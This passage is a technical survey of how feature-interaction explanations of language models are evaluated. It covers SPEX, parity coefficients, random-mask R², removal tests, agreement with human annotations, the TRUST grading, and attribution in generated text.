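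They then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the task of classifying English sentences as grammatically acceptable or not. No one knows the true interactions here, so they checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on in a parse. Group ablation with padding had the best score, 0.757. Using a vector of zeros as the replacement had worked poorly on the formal languages but gave some of the highest scores here. Group ablation with replacements sampled jointly from a text collection scored 0.491, down from 1.00 on palindromes.

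A method that succeeds on a small model with known rules may not succeed on a language model. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the Attribution Generalisation problem. The scores for English are also hard to interpret because a word's grammatical parent is often its neighbour. A method that favoured neighbours would score above 0.5 without detecting any grammar.

Formal languages are still a useful minimum standard. If a method can't find matching brackets under any reasonable replacement, there is little reason to trust it on a 300-word review. But the test covers only pairs, in strings of at most 20 symbols.

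### What R² measures

For longer texts, the usual standard is R² on random masks. Kang et al. and Butler et al. both weight all masks equally.

A random mask of a 300-word text keeps 150 words on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. About 95% of masks keep between 133 and 167 words, and about one in 250 million keeps 200 or more. The phrase "never fails to impress" stays intact in one mask out of 16. R² therefore measures how well a surrogate predicts the model's response to text missing about half its words. The surrogate is usually fitted to similarly masked text, so a high R² provides almost no direct evidence about its accuracy on texts close to the original.

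Even a test on every possible mask can hide large errors near the full text if the errors are averaged. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* tests whether its AND-OR interactions predict the output for all 2ⁿ masks. With 12 words, only 79 of the 4,096 masks keep at least ten, so those 79 would have little weight in an average over all the masks.

Random masks are still useful because they treat every method alike, and testing on new masks shows whether a surrogate has merely fitted noise. Uniform masks also make the parity functions orthonormal, which SPEX needs for its search. Interactions between two or three words can be detected, since a quarter of the masks keep any given pair. The advantage of SPEX and ProxySPEX over additive surrogates is therefore real, but it was measured on text with about half the words masked.

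### A large parity coefficient without a local interaction

Because the basis is orthonormal, omitting a term from a surrogate lowers R² by that term's squared coefficient divided by the total variance, regardless of how much the term matters in the original sentence.

Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "well acted". A classifier gives the review a score of 4 if the mask keeps "superb", or if it keeps both "well" and "acted". Otherwise the score is 0.

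| | Neither "well" nor "acted" | "well" | "acted" | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| "superb" kept | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The original review contains "superb", so "well" and "acted" do not interact there. Their parity coefficient is nevertheless 0.5. This is correct, but the coefficient is a quarter of their average interaction across contexts that include texts nobody wrote. Their AND weight, 4, does not measure their interaction in the original review either, because it describes the pair in an otherwise blank text.

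The interaction of a group T in the full text also depends on every larger group R that contains T:

$$\Delta_T f(\text{all other words})=(-2)^{|T|}\sum_{R\supseteq T}(-1)^{|R|-|T|}F(R)$$

In the example, the coefficient for all three words together is also 0.5, so the pair's interaction is 4 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. A surrogate that left out the three-word term would still have an R² of 0.93, but it would predict an interaction of 2 in the original review. Butler and colleagues use "Fourier coefficient" and "interaction" interchangeably, which makes it easy to confuse the two.

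### Tests that start from the full text

The removal test addresses part of this objection because it starts from the complete text. If removing the surrogate's top features changes the score more than removing those chosen by another method, the surrogate's features are influential in the text as written, even though it was fitted on half-masked versions.

Removing a set of features and measuring the change in score doesn't establish that the features interact. Suppose removing "never" and "fails" lowers the score from 2 to 0. An additive model that scores 0 with neither word, 1.25 and 0.75 with one word each, and 2 with both would show the same drop. The measure also uses the absolute change, so a surrogate gets credit for a large effect even if it predicted the wrong direction. A large change may also come from damage to the sentence rather than from lost information.

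A direct check is to compute the discrete derivative of a pair or group with every other word in place, which takes four queries for a pair and 2ᵏ for a group of k words. Checking 100 groups of up to five words takes at most 3,200 queries, a tenth of what SPEX needs for a text of about 100 words. Kang and colleagues do not include this check among their three measures, but it would distinguish interactions in the full text from averages over texts with words removed. In the film example, it correctly gives zero for "well" and "acted".

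Noise makes the check less reliable for larger groups of words. If each score has an independent error of about 0.1, the error in the interaction is 0.2 for a pair of words and nearly 0.6 for five words.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to masking in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on the explanations models write of their own outputs. They argue that removing words is an unreliable test for large language models. A model may answer from knowledge it acquired in training, and may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment word has been removed. It may also refuse to answer an unnatural prompt, or react to a missing comma.

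The test can still be informative when a model answers from memory. If the model gives the same answer with or without a sentence, an explanation that credits the sentence is wrong, and the test correctly exposes the error. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this. Redundant sentences are an exception, because the model can use one when the other is removed. For HotpotQA, a sensible first step would be to mask the whole passage in a single query to see whether the model needs it at all, since the questions are about Wikipedia facts that the model may have memorized.

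An apparent interaction may only reflect the model's sensitivity to small edits. Changing punctuation, or masking words that should be irrelevant, would give some idea of how much the score varies for this reason. Interactions no larger than that variation shouldn't be taken seriously.

### Agreement with people

Matching human annotations is evidence that an explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it reasonable. The explanation may still not be faithful to what the model does, because the model can reach its answer in a way that people wouldn't. If a classifier calls a harmless sentence misogynous because "Ann" appears near "kitchen", a faithful explanation should contain that pair, though no sensible annotator would mark it. SPEX did well at matching the supporting sentences in HotpotQA, but this is evidence of faithfulness only if the model reasons as the annotators did.

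Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) show the gap in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, which compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. They tested two transformers, BERT and BART, on two datasets. On SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and on FEVER, whether evidence supports a claim. They produced each kind of explanation with three techniques, based on Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients, for a total of 12 combinations of model, dataset and technique.

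One study compared explanations based on single tokens, token pairs and span pairs. It measured faithfulness by masking the same number of important tokens for each kind of explanation and counting how often the prediction changed. Masking changed the prediction most often with single-token explanations in 7 of the 12 combinations tested, and with token pairs in the other 5. When the model was given only the important tokens, span pairs best preserved the prediction in 7 of the 12.

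Single-token explanations did best on the masking test but agreed least with human explanations. By the published scores, they matched the tokens in human explanations less well than random tokens did in 10 of the 12 combinations.

For pairs, the table shows agreement with human-marked interactions as average precision in percent. The three numbers are for Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, in that order.

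| Model and dataset | Span pairs | Random span pairs | Token pairs | Random token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 30.2, 57.4, 39.4 | 33.8 | 29.0, 37.0, 35.1 | 23.4 |
| BERT, FEVER | 19.9, 28.1, 27.5 | 19.3 | 4.0, 10.3, 21.3 | 10.2 |
| BART, SNLI | 37.4, 47.3, 34.2 | 28.3 | 32.4, 35.2, 33.1 | 13.8 |
| BART, FEVER | 22.9, 20.7, 18.7 | 16.8 | 4.7, 2.6, 10.5 | 8.6 |

Span pairs have a higher raw score than token pairs in every combination, but random span pairs also score higher than random token pairs, so using spans raises the score in itself. Token pairs improve more over random choice in 5 of the 6 combinations on SNLI, and span pairs improve more in 5 of the 6 on FEVER.

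Sun and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first model's answers using the explanations. Span pairs helped most in 9 of 12 combinations, adding up to 7.9 points of F1. This result depends on how the explanations are presented. For BERT, span pairs helped most in 5 of 6 combinations when symbols marked them inside the text, but in only 2 of 6 when the same explanations followed the text as a list.

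The comparison is better evidence about the format of explanations than about interactions as defined here. The Shapley-based pair score averages each token's importance when the other is present, so two words that each add 1 to the model's output get a positive pair score even if they don't interact. The score for a pair of spans is computed from the scores of the token pairs inside it, so it doesn't test the spans as units.

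In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reprints this comparison, Sun (2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities. Sun also warns that masking tests may remove useful context or detect only one kind of dependence on the input.

### A tiered evaluation of SPEX

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, proposed a framework called TRUST, which grades interpretation methods on five levels of evidence. They graded SPEX on its use with HotpotQA, where the aim is to show that a model combines facts from different documents:

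| Tier | What the method needs | Grade for SPEX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An accurate model, and explanations that are faithful and relevant to the task | Partial |
| 2 | Review against independent experts or another trusted source | Partial |
| 3 | Stable results that different readers understand in the same way | Unaddressed |
| 4 | Evidence from many datasets and from cases with known answers | Partial |
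| 5 | New predictions that later experiments confirm | Unaddressed |

The main criticism is that people struggle to interpret complicated combinations of features. The human annotations also only list supporting facts, so they can't confirm that a model combined those facts in a particular way. SPEX works with any model, but its tests cover only a handful of datasets.

Contextual decomposition for transformers got "partial" on the first four tiers and "unaddressed" on the last. Iterative random forests, a method that finds interactions in biological data, got the highest grades. Laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions it had proposed for a heart disease.

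The grades are judgements with no numerical thresholds. Sanchez and Yu describe the language-model cases as brief demonstrations. Yu also co-authored every method graded, including SPEX, so the assessment isn't independent, though this makes the low grades more convincing than the high ones.

Both missing tiers, stability and prediction, could be tested in practice. One could check stability by running SPEX again with new random masks and seeing whether the same groups return. To test prediction, one could use an interaction to predict the model's answers to new texts, such as the barge-and-rope version of the trolley problem.

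### The target in generated text

An interaction in a classifier explains a single output, but a language model writes its answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that attribution scores for such a model have no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies five things: the score, what stays fixed, the output to explain, the generation process, and the features that can receive credit.

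Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". It's reasonable to credit the French words already written when explaining why "noir" was the likely next token. But if the question is which part of the prompt led to "noir", the answer should be "black". Every word of the English sentence may matter for the whole translation.

Nguyen measured such differences with integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 short factual questions. When every preceding token could receive credit for the next one, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the rest. Someone who took these scores to show how the prompt influenced the answer would underestimate the question's influence.

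When only the prompt could receive credit, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed too. Its rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.63, and on average only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. Changing the scale had a larger effect. Explaining the same token's probability instead of its log-probability gave a rank correlation of 0.47.

These experiments cover single-token scores, not interactions, but interactions depend on the same choices. SPEX on HotpotQA keeps the stored answer fixed and varies only the prompt, so it explains the whole answer. Interactions add up over the answer's tokens, just as log-probabilities do:

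$$\Delta_T f_{\text{answer}}=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Delta_T f_t$$

Here f_t is the log-probability of answer token t. If two sentences have an interaction of 2 for a name in the answer and −2 for a date, their interaction for the whole answer is zero. Both results are correct, but a researcher who looks only at the whole answer would conclude that the sentences don't interact.

Nguyen also found that checking a method's formal guarantee can be a poor way to test it. Integrated gradients should add up to the full change in score, but on OLMoE they were off by a median of 47% to 121%, depending on the number of steps, largely because the model switches abruptly between groups of weights called experts. The resulting rankings still beat random ones in a deletion test for 91% of the target tokens. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice, so its scores may not add up on such models either.

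### Models and access

The evidence comes mostly from small models. Kang and colleagues measured R² on DistilBERT and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama with weights rounded to 8 bits. Their work with GPT-4o mini was a case study of a single puzzle. The largest model in the experiments described so far is the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which Baniecki and colleagues used for a qualitative demonstration. The same sparsity and R² may not hold for much larger models, which may be able to answer more of the questions without the passage.

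Limited access to a model's probabilities makes it harder to check whether a recovered interaction is real. If the stored answer is several tokens long, the model's interface has to return the probability of text that the user supplies. Many interfaces return probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated, which is enough for a one-word answer such as "True" but not for a paragraph.

If the interface returns only text, a user can estimate the probability of "True" by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. With 100 repetitions, the standard error is up to 5 percentage points for that probability and up to 10 for a pair's interaction. Checking one pair this way takes 400 queries. Running SPEX on a 100-word prompt with the same repetition would take over three million queries, or almost nine hours at 100 queries a second.
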